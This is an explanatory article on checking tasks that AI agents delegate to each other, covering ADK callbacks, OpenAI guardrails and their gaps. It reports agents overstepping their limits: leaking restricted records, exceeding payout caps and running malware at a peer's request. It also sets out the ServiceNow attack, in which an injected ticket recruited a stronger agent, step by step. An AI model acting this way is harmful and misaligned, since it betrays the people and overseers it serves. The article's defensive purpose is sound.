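# Checking the tasks that AI agents delegate to each other: callbacks, input guardrails, scope allowlists and identity checks

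## What can go wrong when one AI agent gives a task to another?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a goal and any accompanying material, then writes a next step. The software carries out that step and feeds back the result, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the task is done. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and office work, and have begun to divide the work among several. For example, one agent might talk with customers while another has access to the payment system, so they have to send each other requests. Programs have always done this, but an agent writes its requests on the spot, using text that may have come from anyone, and the agent that receives a request also decides what to do by reading text.

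### Agents, tools and delegation

A language model alone only produces text. It acts through tools, which are functions that a developer has written and described to the model, such as one that looks up an order. In a tool call, the model outputs a function's name and the values to pass to it, and the surrounding software runs the function. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that keeps track of earlier turns, carries out plans, and changes its environment by calling tools or communicating with other agents.

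Suppose an employee in the support department of an online shop works with an AI support agent. A customer's parcel arrived damaged, and the employee tells the agent to refund the customer 40 dollars on order 1182. The support agent can read orders and write emails but has no access to payments, so it asks a billing agent that has this access to issue the refund. Delegation means that one agent asks another to carry out a task, with some of the authority of the first agent or of the person it works for. Here, the support agent is the delegating agent, the billing agent is the receiving agent, and the authority behind the request is the employee's.

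Delegation takes three forms. In a handoff, the billing agent takes over the conversation with the employee, and the support agent drops out. A developer can instead wrap the billing agent as a tool, so that the support agent calls it much as it would call an order lookup, waits for the answer and keeps control of the conversation. Handoffs and agents-as-tools usually run inside one program that one team controls. In the third form, the billing agent belongs to another department or company and runs on separate servers, so the two agents need a shared protocol to communicate over the network. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open protocol that lets agents on different systems find each other and exchange tasks. The support agent's developer may then know little about the remote agent beyond its published description and its replies.

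According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools that take a well-defined request and return a well-defined answer. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

### Authority and the confused deputy

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which decides what that party may do. The billing agent's server authenticates the support agent by checking a credential that only the support agent should hold. It authorizes the refund by checking that the support agent may refund this amount on this order. A system can authenticate callers correctly without checking what they are allowed to do.

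An agent can also have permission to take actions that its task doesn't cover, because companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, but assign tasks hour by hour. A billing agent's account can probably refund any order in the shop, even if today's task covers only order 1182. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines *P* as the set of actions the platform permits an agent to take, and *D* as the subset of *P* that the agent's assignment covers. A violation is an action that is in *P* but outside *D* and that changes something. Kanchi compares this to an engineer with access to live systems who restarts another team's service unasked, which is an incident even though the access controls allowed it.

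Attackers exploit that gap through prompt injection. They put text in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and word it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The model receives its user's request and the email as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell which parts it should follow as instructions.

The harm grows when the agent has more authority than the attacker. A confused deputy is a program with more authority than its caller, tricked into using that authority on the caller's behalf. The idea is older than language models, and *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) credits the first description to Hardy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal condition. Let *R* be the set of pairs (party, resource) in which the party may use the resource. A confused-deputy attack takes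 place when an agent acts for a user on a resource, and *R* contains (agent, resource) but not (user, resource). Suppose an employee with a genuine login but no right to see the personnel database asks for everyone's salary. If the agent fetches the figures with its own administrative access, it is the confused deputy.

The confusion is harder to detect when several agents are involved, because no single program has all the relevant information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user lets a coordinating agent summarize the invoices in an inbox, which requires only read access. One message contains a planted request for a payment. The coordinating agent passes the request to a finance agent without including the read-only limit on its own task. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays. The service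 authenticated its caller correctly, but it had no information showing that a sentence in an email had caused the call.

### A help-desk ticket that recruited a stronger agent

The ServiceNow case follows this pattern closely. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run their help desks and internal records, and Now Assist is its AI product. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni disclosed that Now Assist agents could recruit one another for an attacker's purposes, The Hacker News reported. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, had shown this in his own test set-up.

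He deployed several agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One of them read incident tickets and sorted them, which sounds about as harmless as an agent can be. Another could read, create and update records across a large family of tables. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. The attack then went like this:

1. The ordinary user filed a ticket and put an instruction to AI agents in its description. The instruction aimed at the contents of a confidential ticket, which the user had no right to open.
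2. The administrator had the sorting agent process the new ticket.
3. The sorting agent read the description and took the instruction as part of its job. The work called for more than sorting, so the platform's orchestrator, a component that searches for the most suitable agent for a task, brought in the record-management agent.
4. The record-management agent opened the confidential ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket. It could do so because Now Assist agents run, unless someone configures them otherwise, with the rights of whoever started the interaction. That was the administrator.
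5. The ordinary user opened their own ticket and read the result.

Costello used more elaborate instructions to get an agent to give an attacker's account the administrator role. He could also send data outside the company on a system with outgoing email.

Three default settings made the recruiting possible: the language model supported agent discovery, agents in the same channel automatically joined one team, and every published agent was visible to the others on its team. The attack also required the powerful agent's tools to run without a person approving each action. AppOmni does not describe that as a default, and the system-wide switch that forces tools to run unsupervised is off by default. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was active throughout the attack.

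According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security staff confirmed that the agents behaved as intended, and the company then clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a monitor for AI agents, which its article recommends more than once. The article also names the settings and lists the steps in order, so anyone with a test system can try them. AppOmni's other advice costs nothing extra. It recommends requiring a person's approval for tools that change records or send email, and splitting agents into small teams so that an agent that reads strangers' text cannot call on one with broad powers.

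The access controls worked in a narrow sense, since the ordinary user could not open the confidential ticket and the administrator could. But no part of the system checked whether the change to the record matched the administrator's request.

### Whether the receiving agent refuses

The model inside the stronger agent might have refused such a request. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested how models behave in that position. They built an agent that answers questions from a store of documents and can call on a second agent with access to a computer's command line. One document contained a hidden command that installs malware and opens the machine to remote control. When a user asked an ordinary question, the first agent retrieved the document and passed the command along, and the researchers recorded whether the second agent ran it. For comparison, they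 tried the same malware on a single agent, with the command either given directly by the user or hidden in the document.

In a test of 18 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 18 ran malware when a peer agent asked them to. Seventeen ran it when the request came directly from the user, and 15 when it came from a document.

For the 100% figure, the researchers counted a model as vulnerable if it complied even once across six versions of the malicious prompt, with up to three attempts at each. When a peer made the request, one prompt succeeded with every model, but the least successful worked on only nine. The paper's first version covered 17 models, of which 14 (82.4%) complied with a peer's request; Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and one of the Qwen3 models did not. The older figure is still cited, for example in *Security Considerations for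 Multi-agent Systems* (2026). In the paper's current version, each of those three models complies with at least four of the six prompts.

The revision weakens the paper's best-known claim, that models do for a peer agent what they refuse to do for a person. In the first version, 41.2% of models were vulnerable to a user and 82.4% to a peer. In the revision, the figures are 94.4% and 100%, and only one model, a Llama 4, refused the user every time but complied with the peer. Across all pairings of model and prompt, the malware ran in roughly three quarters of cases when the request came from a user and four fifths when it came from a peer. Some models do show a real difference. Claude 4 Sonnet complied with one of the six prompts from a user and four from a peer. But the paper better supports the simpler finding that models of that generation would install malware when another agent told them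 to.

It is also uncertain whether trust in a peer explains the difference. In the direct test, the model saw the command along with emphatic instructions to obey it. In an exchange from the two-agent test that Lupinacci and colleagues published, the first agent passed on only the command, so the second agent had less reason to be suspicious.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, separated the effects of wording, delegation and claimed approval. They wrote 30 harmful requests both bluntly and as routine office tasks, so that a transfer to an attacker became the payment of a vendor's invoice. They sent these to four small models, either directly or through a planning agent, and in some conditions they told the receiving model in its instructions that the planner had validated and approved the task. Office language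 raised compliance from 43% to 64% for GPT-4o-mini and from 9% to 23% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect was similar for DeepSeek's model, but there was no clear effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 once the researchers added 84 more scenarios.

The claim of approval did not have such a consistent effect. It raised compliance from 41% to 57% for DeepSeek's model, barely changed it for GPT-4o-mini, and lowered it from 26% to 9% for Claude Haiku. Telling the models to evaluate the task independently cut compliance sharply. The percentages are rough, because the models in this study wrote text without using tools and another model graded their answers. Still, the result closely fits the ServiceNow case. When a delegating agent restates an injected instruction as a tidy work order, it removes the features that might have made the receiving agent suspicious.

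All of these models are old by late-2026 standards. Related studies of newer models have had mixed results. Anthropic had an agent make decisions based on reports from four peers, one of which lied at a fixed rate, and newer Claude models were better at discounting the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time in a routing task, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In *Under the Influence* (2026), however, a malicious adviser cut Claude Opus 4.8's performance by 75% on web navigation, but by only 10% on merging code.

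In Kanchi's experiment, two agents compete for a shared resource, and each can interfere with the other's work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of the 100 episodes, while older models interfered in about nine out of ten. This is a large improvement in staying within an assignment. But neither agent asks the other for anything, so the experiment doesn't show what the same models would do if a trusted colleague made a reasonable-sounding request to step outside their assignment.

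Lupinacci and colleagues also found that the outcome could depend on what the receiving agent's tool allowed, rather than on the model. They repeated the two-agent test on three models, replacing the open command line with a tool that could only ping a network address (check whether a machine responds). None of the three ran the malware, because the receiving agent picked out the address and dropped the rest. When the tool was instead a file-search tool that also has an option for running commands, all three ran the malware.

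### One refund and four bad requests

The refund on order 1182 is a good request because an employee with the authority to grant it wanted it, and the support agent passed it on accurately. In this example, the employee can grant refunds of up to 100 dollars each. Four bad variants of the request go wrong at different points, and callbacks, guardrails, allowlists and identity checks each address a different part of the problem.

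In one variant, the support agent reads a customer's email containing an injected instruction and asks the billing agent to export the customer list. The billing agent can do this because it needs customer records to send invoices, but no one in the support department should receive the list. The billing agent is then a confused deputy, a role current models fall into easily. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated office workflows with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one workflow, an agent relayed questions to a specialist agent that could see restricted records. Restricted information reached a person who had no right to it in 70 of 90 runs, even though no attacker was involved. The specialist had a channel for checking what the requester was allowed to see, but it never used it to ask. In the personnel scenario, salaries never leaked but performance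 ratings did in 21 of 30 runs, so the models seem to have protected only the information that looked sensitive.

In another variant, the support agent asks the billing agent to refund 900 dollars on order 1182. The task type and the order are right but the amount is wrong, so a check that looks only at the task's name will pass the request. The support agent may have followed an injected instruction or misread a price, and the billing agent sees the same request in either case.

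An impostor's request can be identical to the legitimate one, with the same amount of 40 dollars and the same order number, 1182. The sender is another program that has found the billing agent's address and poses as the support agent. The billing agent can't detect the impostor by reading the message more carefully, because nothing in the message is wrong.

Finally, the billing agent receives twelve separate requests for 90-dollar refunds. Each is below the employee's limit, but together they total 1,080 dollars. Ma and colleagues also tested a similar case, in which five service agents dealt in turn with the same customer. Each agent had its own limit on the compensation it could pay, and there was a cap on the total. The agents could look up earlier payments, but they exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and each of the ten models did so at least once. Under stronger pressure to perform,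 the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often.

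## Where around a call can a callback stop a delegated task?

The model only writes the tool call and a program runs it, so all four bad requests have to pass through ordinary software before any money moves. A developer can put a check between those two steps instead of relying on the model's judgment. Writing "ask for approval before paying" into the agent's instructions is easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop (Seroter, 2026, *How to force your custom agent to stop and seek human approval*).

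A callback, or hook, is a function that a developer writes and the agent framework runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for building agents, can run callbacks before and after each agent run, model call and tool call. OpenAI's framework has comparable checks called guardrails.

### One refund, hook by hook

Suppose the support agent and the billing agent run in one ADK program, and the developer has wrapped the billing agent as a tool. The employee asks for the 40-dollar refund on order 1182. Going by Google's *Types of Callbacks* and Google's *Callbacks*, the hooks run in this order:

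1. **Before agent.** The support agent's first hook can read the session state, a store of named values that ADK keeps for the conversation. If the hook returns a message, ADK skips the agent and uses the message as its answer.
2. **Before model.** This hook receives everything that is about to go to the model, including the instructions and the conversation so far. It can edit this material. It can also return a response of its own, which ADK then treats as if the model had written it.
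3. **After model.** The model has now written a call to the billing agent, but nothing has run yet. The hook receives the model's response and can replace it.
4. **Before tool.** This hook receives the tool, the arguments that the model wrote, and a context object that gives access to the session state. If the hook returns nothing (`None` in Python), the tool runs, with any changes the hook has made to the arguments. If it returns a dictionary, which is a set of named values, ADK skips the tool and gives the dictionary to the model as the tool's result.
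5. **The billing agent runs.** It has its own six hooks, so steps 1 to 4 repeat inside it. Its before-tool hook runs just before the function that pays out the money.
6. **After tool.** The support agent's hook receives the billing agent's reply and can replace it before the model reads it.
7. **The model answers.** The support agent's model reads the reply and writes an answer for the employee, with the model hooks running around this call too.
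8. **After agent.** The last hook can add a message to the agent's output.

ADK has no separate signal for a refusal. A before-tool hook can return an error for a forbidden request or a saved answer for a repeated one, and Google's *Design Patterns and Best Practices for Callbacks* recommends the hook for both purposes. In either case the run continues. If the hook blocks a refund, the model receives "not permitted" as the result of its call and may try again with a different amount or another tool. The check therefore has to cover every attempt and every tool that could issue a refund.

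The two before-tool hooks protect against different things. The support agent's hook can stop a request before the billing agent's model reads it, so an injected instruction never reaches the agent with access to payments. But if the support agent sends its request as one sentence, the amount is in the text rather than in its own field. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* warns that a before-tool check may not work when the information it needs isn't directly visible in the parameters. The billing agent's hook runs later, but it receives the order number and amount that the payment function is about to use, whichever agent asked for the refund.

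### Transfers and remote agents

Google's *Multi-Agent Systems in ADK* explains that the support agent's model starts a handoff by writing a call to a function named `transfer_to_agent`. ADK intercepts the call, looks up the agent and switches to it. In Google's examples, the call's only argument is the target agent's name. A hook that receives this call can be used to check that the billing agent is about to take over, but not that the task is a 900-dollar refund.

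The support agent's after-model hook receives the transfer, because the transfer is part of the model's response. The documentation is less clear about whether the before-tool hook also runs. Google's list of what the tool hooks cover includes ordinary functions and agents wrapped as tools, but does not mention transfers. But a Google logging plugin records the origin of every tool call, and the possible origins include sub-agents, remote A2A agents and transfers. This suggests that the tool hooks run for all three, but a developer who relies on this should test it in the installed version.

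The check is safer on the billing agent itself. Its before-agent hook runs when the agent starts, and its before-tool hook runs before the payment. After a handoff, these are the only agent-level hooks around the task, because the support agent is no longer involved.

The support agent's developer has fewer hooks to use when the billing agent is remote. ADK represents the remote agent with a local stand-in object, which has the before-agent and after-agent hooks that every ADK agent has. It lacks the model and tool hooks, which are only available on agents that run a language model inside the program. The developer can therefore inspect what goes out to the billing agent and what comes back, but the payment function runs on someone else's server, and only that server's owner can put a hook in front of it.

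### Comparing what the model wrote with what the code knows

A callback only helps if it has something trustworthy to compare the request with. Google points out that a tool receives arguments, which the model sets, and context, which the developer's code can set. A check should test the arguments against the context.

Google's example is a mismatch between user IDs. The application stores the current user's ID in the session state. When the model later writes a tool call that includes a user ID, perhaps to look up an account, a before-tool hook compares the two IDs. If they differ, the hook returns an error and the tool doesn't run. An injected instruction can make the model write any ID, but it can't change the stored one. The hook doesn't have to work out whether the text is malicious, because it only compares two strings.

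The rule is easy to break by accident, because the session state can also hold text from a model. ADK has a setting that automatically saves an agent's final answer in the state, under a name the developer chooses, so that the next agent can read it. Google also suggests saving parts of tool results there. If the support agent's answer is saved as `approved_amount`, a hook that compares the request with `approved_amount` is checking the model's request against the model's own answer. The comparison is useful only with values that the developer's own code writes from a login or a database.

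In the Python version of Google's example, if the application never stored an ID and the model also left it out, both lookups return `None`, so the values match and the call goes through. The Go version blocks the call in that case. The Python version also expects a context argument that, according to Google, ADK doesn't pass to this hook, so a developer who copies it will get an error message instead of a working check.

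The refund check below follows the rule. It assumes that requests to the billing agent have separate fields for the task, order, amount and employee. Before the run starts, the help-desk software stores the employee's ID, their 100-dollar limit, and the order number on the ticket they have open.

```
before_tool(tool, args, tool_context):
    if tool.name != "billing_agent":
        return None                              # other checks cover other tools

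    known = tool_context.state                   # values the shop's code stored

    if args.task != "refund" or args.order != known.open_order:
        return {"error": "not permitted"}        # REFUSE

    args.employee = known.employee_id            # ALTER

    if args.amount > known.refund_limit:
        answer = tool_context.tool_confirmation
        if answer is missing:
            tool_context.request_confirmation("Refund {amount} on {order}?")
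            return {"status": "waiting"}         # PAUSE
        if not answer.confirmed:
            return {"error": "approval denied"}  # REFUSE

    return None                                  # ALLOW
```

A real version would also refuse if any of the stored values were missing or if the amount were not a positive number.

The genuine request, for 40 dollars on order 1182, reaches the last line and goes ahead. The request to export the customer list gets an error because the task isn't a refund. The 900-dollar request has the right task and order but exceeds the limit, so it waits for a person.

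The line that alters the request replaces whatever ID the model wrote with the employee's real one. This is safe because the new value comes from the shop's code, but it can hide a problem. If the model wrote someone else's ID, something has probably gone wrong, and Google's mismatch check would have caught it. ADK also doesn't report the change to the model. In a demonstration by Google, a hook changes "Canada" to "France" in a call that looks up capital cities, so the model receives "Paris" in response to a call about Canada. If a hook cut a refund from 900 dollars to 100 in the same way, the support agent might tell the customer to expect 900, so it is better to refuse or pause the call than to alter the amount.

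To alter a call, the hook must change the arguments in place and return nothing. It is easy to return the changed arguments by mistake, as Google's own Go sample does in one branch, with a comment that the tool will proceed. A few lines later, the sample returns the same kind of value to block the tool, and ADK can't distinguish between the two.

The check doesn't stop the twelve refunds of 90 dollars if all are for the open order, because the hook checks each call separately. An after-tool hook could record every completed refund, and the before-tool hook could then compare the running total with a cap. Session state is a poor place for that total because the twelve requests may arrive in twelve conversations. ADK can also keep state for a user or a whole application, but two agents running in parallel can both read the total before either has updated it. A payment database that checks the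 cap and adds the refund in a single step avoids this problem.

The impostor's request never passes through the support agent, so none of the support agent's hooks run. The billing agent's hook does run, but it can distinguish this request from the genuine one only if the billing agent's code has already verified who is calling.

### Pausing for human approval

A supervisor may take hours to look at a 900-dollar refund, and a program can't reasonably keep a call open for that long. ADK therefore ends the run and picks it up again later. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes the cycle for a tool that asks for approval itself, and a before-tool hook can start it in the same way:

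1. The tool or hook asks for confirmation. It supplies a hint, which is a text for the person who will decide, and it can specify what data it expects back. The refund does not go out.
2. ADK adds a special function call named `adk_request_confirmation`, with its own ID, to the stored conversation. The application can show it as a dialog box or send it on by email or chat.
3. The person's decision comes back as a response to that function call. It has to carry the same ID and name, and it contains a yes or no and any extra data.
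4. ADK runs the original call again. This time the context object contains the decision, so the code gets past the point where it stopped before.

In the refund check, the hook starts again from the beginning after the pause, which is useful because the situation may have changed. If the employee has since closed the ticket and opened another, the order number no longer matches, and the hook refuses the refund even though a supervisor approved it.

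A developer doesn't need a hook to pause an ordinary function, because ADK has a setting that makes the function wait for confirmation, either always or only when a rule applies. In Google's example, a reimbursement function requires confirmation for amounts above 1,000 dollars. In another example, an employee requests days off and the manager replies with a number of days, not just a confirmation. The code grants the smaller number, so the manager can reduce the request but can't grant more than the employee asked for.

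Google's requirements for the reply cover its ID, name and contents, but not who sent it. In the TypeScript version of the reimbursement example, the tool reports that a large payment was "approved by manager" after any positive reply, even one from the person who asked for the money. In the shop, the dialog box would most naturally appear in the conversation with the employee, who lacks the authority to approve 900 dollars. So the application has to send the question to a supervisor and verify that the supervisor answered it.

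If the support agent's model writes the hint, an injected instruction can get the payment described as a routine correction. Such office language worked on several of the models Liu and colleagues tested, and it may well work on a busy supervisor. The refund check avoids this by building the hint from the order number and the amount.

While the run is paused, the call is stored, and someone with access to the storage could change the amount after the supervisor has approved it. Google's *Plugins* lists an add-on called Tool Call Integrity that guards against this tampering. It signs each stored function call with a secret key and runs the tool only if the signature still matches. It doesn't check tools that run as steps in a fixed workflow.

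Google still labels the confirmation feature experimental. As of June 2026, Google listed the feature as not supporting `DatabaseSessionService`, which keeps conversations in a database, or `VertexAiSessionService`, which keeps them in Google's cloud. This is a serious limitation for the 900-dollar case, because a pause of several hours needs storage that survives a server restart.

### Checks that let a call through by accident

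A before hook that returns `None` lets the call proceed, and a Python function that ends without a return statement also returns `None`. If a developer forgets the return statement in one branch of the refund check, the hook lets through every refund that reaches that branch.

Errors can have the same effect. A check fails open if it lets requests through when it breaks, and fails closed if it refuses them. Google advises developers to catch errors inside their callbacks, so that a faulty callback doesn't crash the whole process, and to decide whether the run should stop. This is sensible for a callback that writes a log. But if the error handler in a security check only records the problem, it returns `None` and the refund goes out, so the handler has to return a refusal.

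A developer can also attach several callbacks to one hook. ADK runs them in order and stops at the first one that returns a result. If a callback that returns cached answers comes before a permission check, the check doesn't run when the cache has an answer. ADK also skips the tool, so no refund goes out, but an agent could receive a cached customer record that it has no right to.

If a before-tool hook has a single callback and it returns an empty dictionary, ADK skips the tool and gives the model an empty result. If the hook has a list of callbacks, an empty dictionary doesn't stop the chain, and ADK uses the last value they return. Suppose a permission check returns an empty dictionary to refuse a refund, and a logging callback after it returns `None`. Under Google's documented rule, the last value is now `None`, so the refund goes ahead. For tool-error callbacks, an empty dictionary does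 end the chain. Including an error message in every refusal avoids the problem.

A later callback can also undo an earlier one's check. According to Google's *ADK for TypeScript*, if one callback changes the arguments, the next one receives the changed version. A callback that approves a 40-dollar refund offers no protection if a later one converts the currency or fills in a default amount, so the permission check should run after everything that edits the request.

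The after-agent hook runs too late to remove a bad answer. By then the agent may have called its model several times and put out several messages, and the hook can only add another. If the billing agent has written out a customer's bank details, the hook can add an apology below them but can't delete them. The comments in Google's sample code describe this as replacing the output, though the text around the code explains that it can't. A developer needs the after-model hook to change what the model wrote, and the after-tool hook to change what another agent sent back. The after-agent hook also doesn't run if the before-agent hook has stopped the agent, so a log that depends on it will miss those refusals.

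In live sessions, the user and the model can both send data at any time, as on a voice call. Google notes that the model hooks run at different points in these sessions and that blocking has different effects. In the Go version of ADK, the model hooks don't run in live sessions at all.

AWS's Strands Agents SDK has hooks at nearly the same points but handles refusals differently. A Strands callback receives an object that describes the call. Instead of returning a value, it can edit the arguments in that object or set a field that cancels the call. A developer can't confuse an altered request with a refusal, because these are separate operations. Strands can also interrupt a run to wait for a person. As in ADK, a callback that does nothing lets the call proceed.

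### Why Google recommends plugins for security

A callback covers only the agent that the developer gave it to. Suppose the support agent has the refund check, and a colleague later adds a returns agent that can also call the billing agent. Unless the colleague adds the same check to it, the returns agent can request any refund. In AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow, the request reached a powerful agent through an agent that only sorted tickets, which few developers would have thought to guard.

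An ADK plugin is a module with the same hooks, but the developer registers it once with the runner, the component that executes all the agents in a program. Its hooks then apply to every agent, model call and tool call that the runner manages, including those of agents added later. Google recommends plugins for any security policy that isn't specific to one agent, mainly because developers don't have to repeat the configuration for each agent. A plugin can also inspect the user's message before any agent starts and end the run at that point.

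Plugins also handle errors more safely. According to Google, if a plugin's callback breaks, the error reaches the developer's code as a `RuntimeError`. The run stops unless that code handles the error and continues, so a broken refund check blocks refunds until someone repairs it. A plugin that catches its own errors and returns `None` still fails open.

Plugin hooks run before the agents' callbacks, and if a plugin returns a value, ADK skips the agent's callback for that hook. This does little harm before a tool call, because ADK skips the tool too, but after a tool call it can disable a check. For example, a plugin might reformat every tool result and return the new version. ADK then skips the support agent's after-tool callback, which was supposed to remove bank details from the billing agent's reply. A plugin that only observes should return `None`.

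Plugins and agent callbacks also treat empty values differently. A plugin that returns an empty dictionary ends the chain, but in a list of agent callbacks the chain continues. A developer who moves a working check from one to the other should test its refusals again.

A plugin applies only within its runner. When one agent calls another as a tool, ADK starts a separate runner for the second agent and passes the plugins on to it by default. For the Kotlin version, Google documents a setting that stops plugins from being passed on, which leaves the second agent with none. A refund plugin on the support agent's runner would then still check the request to the billing agent, but not the payment that the billing agent makes. A remote billing agent runs under its owner's runner, so the owner has to install a check there.

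## When do input guardrails run, and what do they miss?

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a framework for building agents in Python or TypeScript, uses guardrails for these checks. A guardrail is a function that receives a message, an answer or a tool call and determines whether the run can continue. Guardrails run at fewer points than ADK's hooks, and the gaps are easy to overlook. For example, an input guardrail attached to the billing agent does not run when the support agent hands off to it, so it doesn't check what the support agent sends.

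### Three kinds of guardrail

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes three kinds of guardrail. Input and output guardrails belong to an agent, and check the user's message at the start of a run and the final answer, respectively. A tool guardrail belongs to a function tool, a tool the developer has written as an ordinary function, and can check the arguments before the function runs and the result afterwards.

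Input and output guardrails can stop a run through a tripwire. The guardrail returns a result with a true-or-false field, called `tripwire_triggered` in Python. If it is true, the SDK raises an exception and halts the run. The application has to catch the exception and determine what the user sees.

A tool guardrail can halt the run too, or it can reject only the call and supply a message. The SDK then skips the function and gives the message to the model, which can try again, as it can after a refusal in ADK. Rejecting the call suits a refund slightly over the limit, because the support agent can explain the problem to the employee. An attempt to export the customer list is a better reason to halt the run.

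### One handoff, guardrail by guardrail

Suppose the developer gives each agent an input and an output guardrail, and every function tool a tool guardrail. The employee asks for the 40-dollar refund. The support agent reads the customer's email, which contains an injected instruction to export the customer list, then hands off to the billing agent.

| Step | Guardrails that run | Guardrails that don't run |
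|---|---|---|
| The employee's message reaches the support agent | Support agent's input guardrail | |
| The support agent reads the email with a function tool | The email tool's guardrails | Support agent's input guardrail |
| The support agent's model calls `transfer_to_billing_agent` | None | Tool guardrails, support agent's output guardrail |
| The billing agent receives the conversation | None | Billing agent's input guardrail |
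| The billing agent calls a payment or export function | That function's tool guardrails | |
| The billing agent answers the employee | Billing agent's output guardrail | |

Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a run, and a handoff continues the same run. The support agent's input guardrail therefore checks one harmless sentence from the employee, and the injected instruction arrives a step later. Only the email tool's guardrail can catch that instruction before the handoff. A developer can also set input guardrails for a whole run, but according to OpenAI's *Running agents*, these too apply to the initial user input.

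The billing agent's output guardrail does run, but only after the agent has finished its work, so it can keep a list of customers out of the answer but can't reverse a refund the agent has already issued.

A check on the values attached to a handoff can miss what the next agent is asked to do. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes how a developer can make the model attach a small set of structured values, such as a reason and a priority, and have a function named `onHandoff` receive them. The billing agent still gets the whole conversation unless the developer filters it. The attached values could name a 40-dollar refund while the conversation contains a request for 900 dollars, and a check on the values would find nothing wrong.

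Two other handoff settings are more useful. An input filter can remove earlier tool calls and their results from the history, so the customer's email never reaches the billing agent. The developer can also make the handoff available only in certain runs, such as those where the logged-in employee is allowed to grant refunds.

### Calls that bypass tool guardrails

Tool guardrails don't apply to handoffs, because the SDK runs handoffs through separate code even though it presents them to the model as tools. OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the guardrails documentation, has the fullest list of exceptions for TypeScript. Besides handoffs, it lists hosted tools, which run on OpenAI's servers, and the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. The function that wraps an agent as a tool, `asTool()`, has no option for attaching a tool guardrail.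 *Guardrails*, a mirror of OpenAI's Python documentation, lists the same exceptions.

The hosted tools include connections to remote servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer tools to agents. If a payment company provides its refund function over MCP and the shop uses OpenAI's hosted connection, the shop can't run a tool guardrail before a refund. It can instead call the payment company from its own function tool, which can have a guardrail, or rely on a check at the company's end. Tool guardrails also don't cover the shell tool, which is a concern because the second agent in Lupinacci and colleagues' malware tests had an open command line.

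When an agent is wrapped as a tool, its input guardrail should still check the delegated message, because the agent runs separately from its caller and so should count as the first agent of its own run. OpenAI doesn't say this explicitly for `asTool()`, so a developer should test it. The function tools inside the billing agent keep their own guardrails either way.

### When the guardrail finishes too late

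By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent, so the user doesn't have to wait for the check. If the tripwire triggers, the SDK stops the agent, but the agent may already have run tools. If the developer sets `run_in_parallel` to false, the guardrail runs in blocking mode, and the agent doesn't start until the guardrail has finished.

OpenAI measured how long a prompt injection detector that uses a language model took to check inputs. With the default model, half of the checks took longer than 1.5 seconds and one in twenty took longer than 2.6 seconds. With GPT-5, the median was 4 seconds. A database lookup or a payment can easily finish in that time.

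In the refund example, the guardrail will often finish before the payment is made, because the support agent's model first has to write a handoff and the billing agent's model then has to write a payment call. But parallel mode doesn't guarantee that order. Parallel mode is reasonable when the agents in a run can only read harmless data. If any agent can move money or send email, blocking mode is worth the delay.

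NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*, a copy of the release notes for the SDK's Python version, lists a bug fix for streamed runs, in which the application receives the output piece by piece as the model writes it. The fix stops tool execution once an input guardrail is known to have tripped. Before the fix, tools could apparently keep running after that point.

A blocked message can also reach the model later. If an application adds the user's message to the conversation history before the guardrail has passed it, the model receives it on every later turn. In a handoff, the billing agent would receive it too. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library, a separate package of ready-made checks, therefore recommends adding messages to the history only after they pass the checks.

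### Fixed rules and second models

Some guardrails apply a fixed rule. OpenAI's example of a tool guardrail rejects a call if its arguments contain "sk-", the prefix of OpenAI's secret keys. This check takes almost no time and always gives the same answer for the same text. But it would also reject a refund for a "desk-lamp" or a "risk-free trial", since both contain "sk-", and it would let through a password without that prefix.

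Rules work better on separate fields with known values, as in the refund check for ADK. No short rule can detect whether a paragraph in a customer's email is an instruction to an agent, so developers often use a second model for that check.

In OpenAI's example of a model-based guardrail, a small agent detects whether a customer is asking for help with maths homework. It returns its reasoning and a true-or-false value that determines whether the guardrail trips. The same design can look for injected instructions, but the guardrail model also reads the attacker's text and can follow instructions in it, just as the main model can. When the SDK came out in March 2025, Willison commented in *OpenAI Agents SDK* that parts of this looked like an attempt to solve AI security problems with more AI.

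Giving the reviewing model less text reduces the problem. For agents that do security testing, OpenAI recommends sending the reviewer the agent's exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. For example, a reviewer that receives "export the customer list" and "the employee asked for a refund" doesn't have to read the email that led the agent to propose the export.

The injection detector in OpenAI's Guardrails library similarly checks whether each tool call fits what the user asked for. In OpenAI's example of a mismatch, a user asks to schedule a meeting with a colleague and the agent also looks up the user's bank accounts.

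Delegation can undermine this comparison. If the billing agent starts in a separate run, its first message comes from the support agent and replaces the employee's request. Suppose an injected instruction has made the support agent ask for the customer list. The billing agent's export call then matches that request, and a detector that has only the billing agent's conversation would probably pass it. To catch the mismatch, the detector would also need the employee's original message.

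### How often the detectors are wrong

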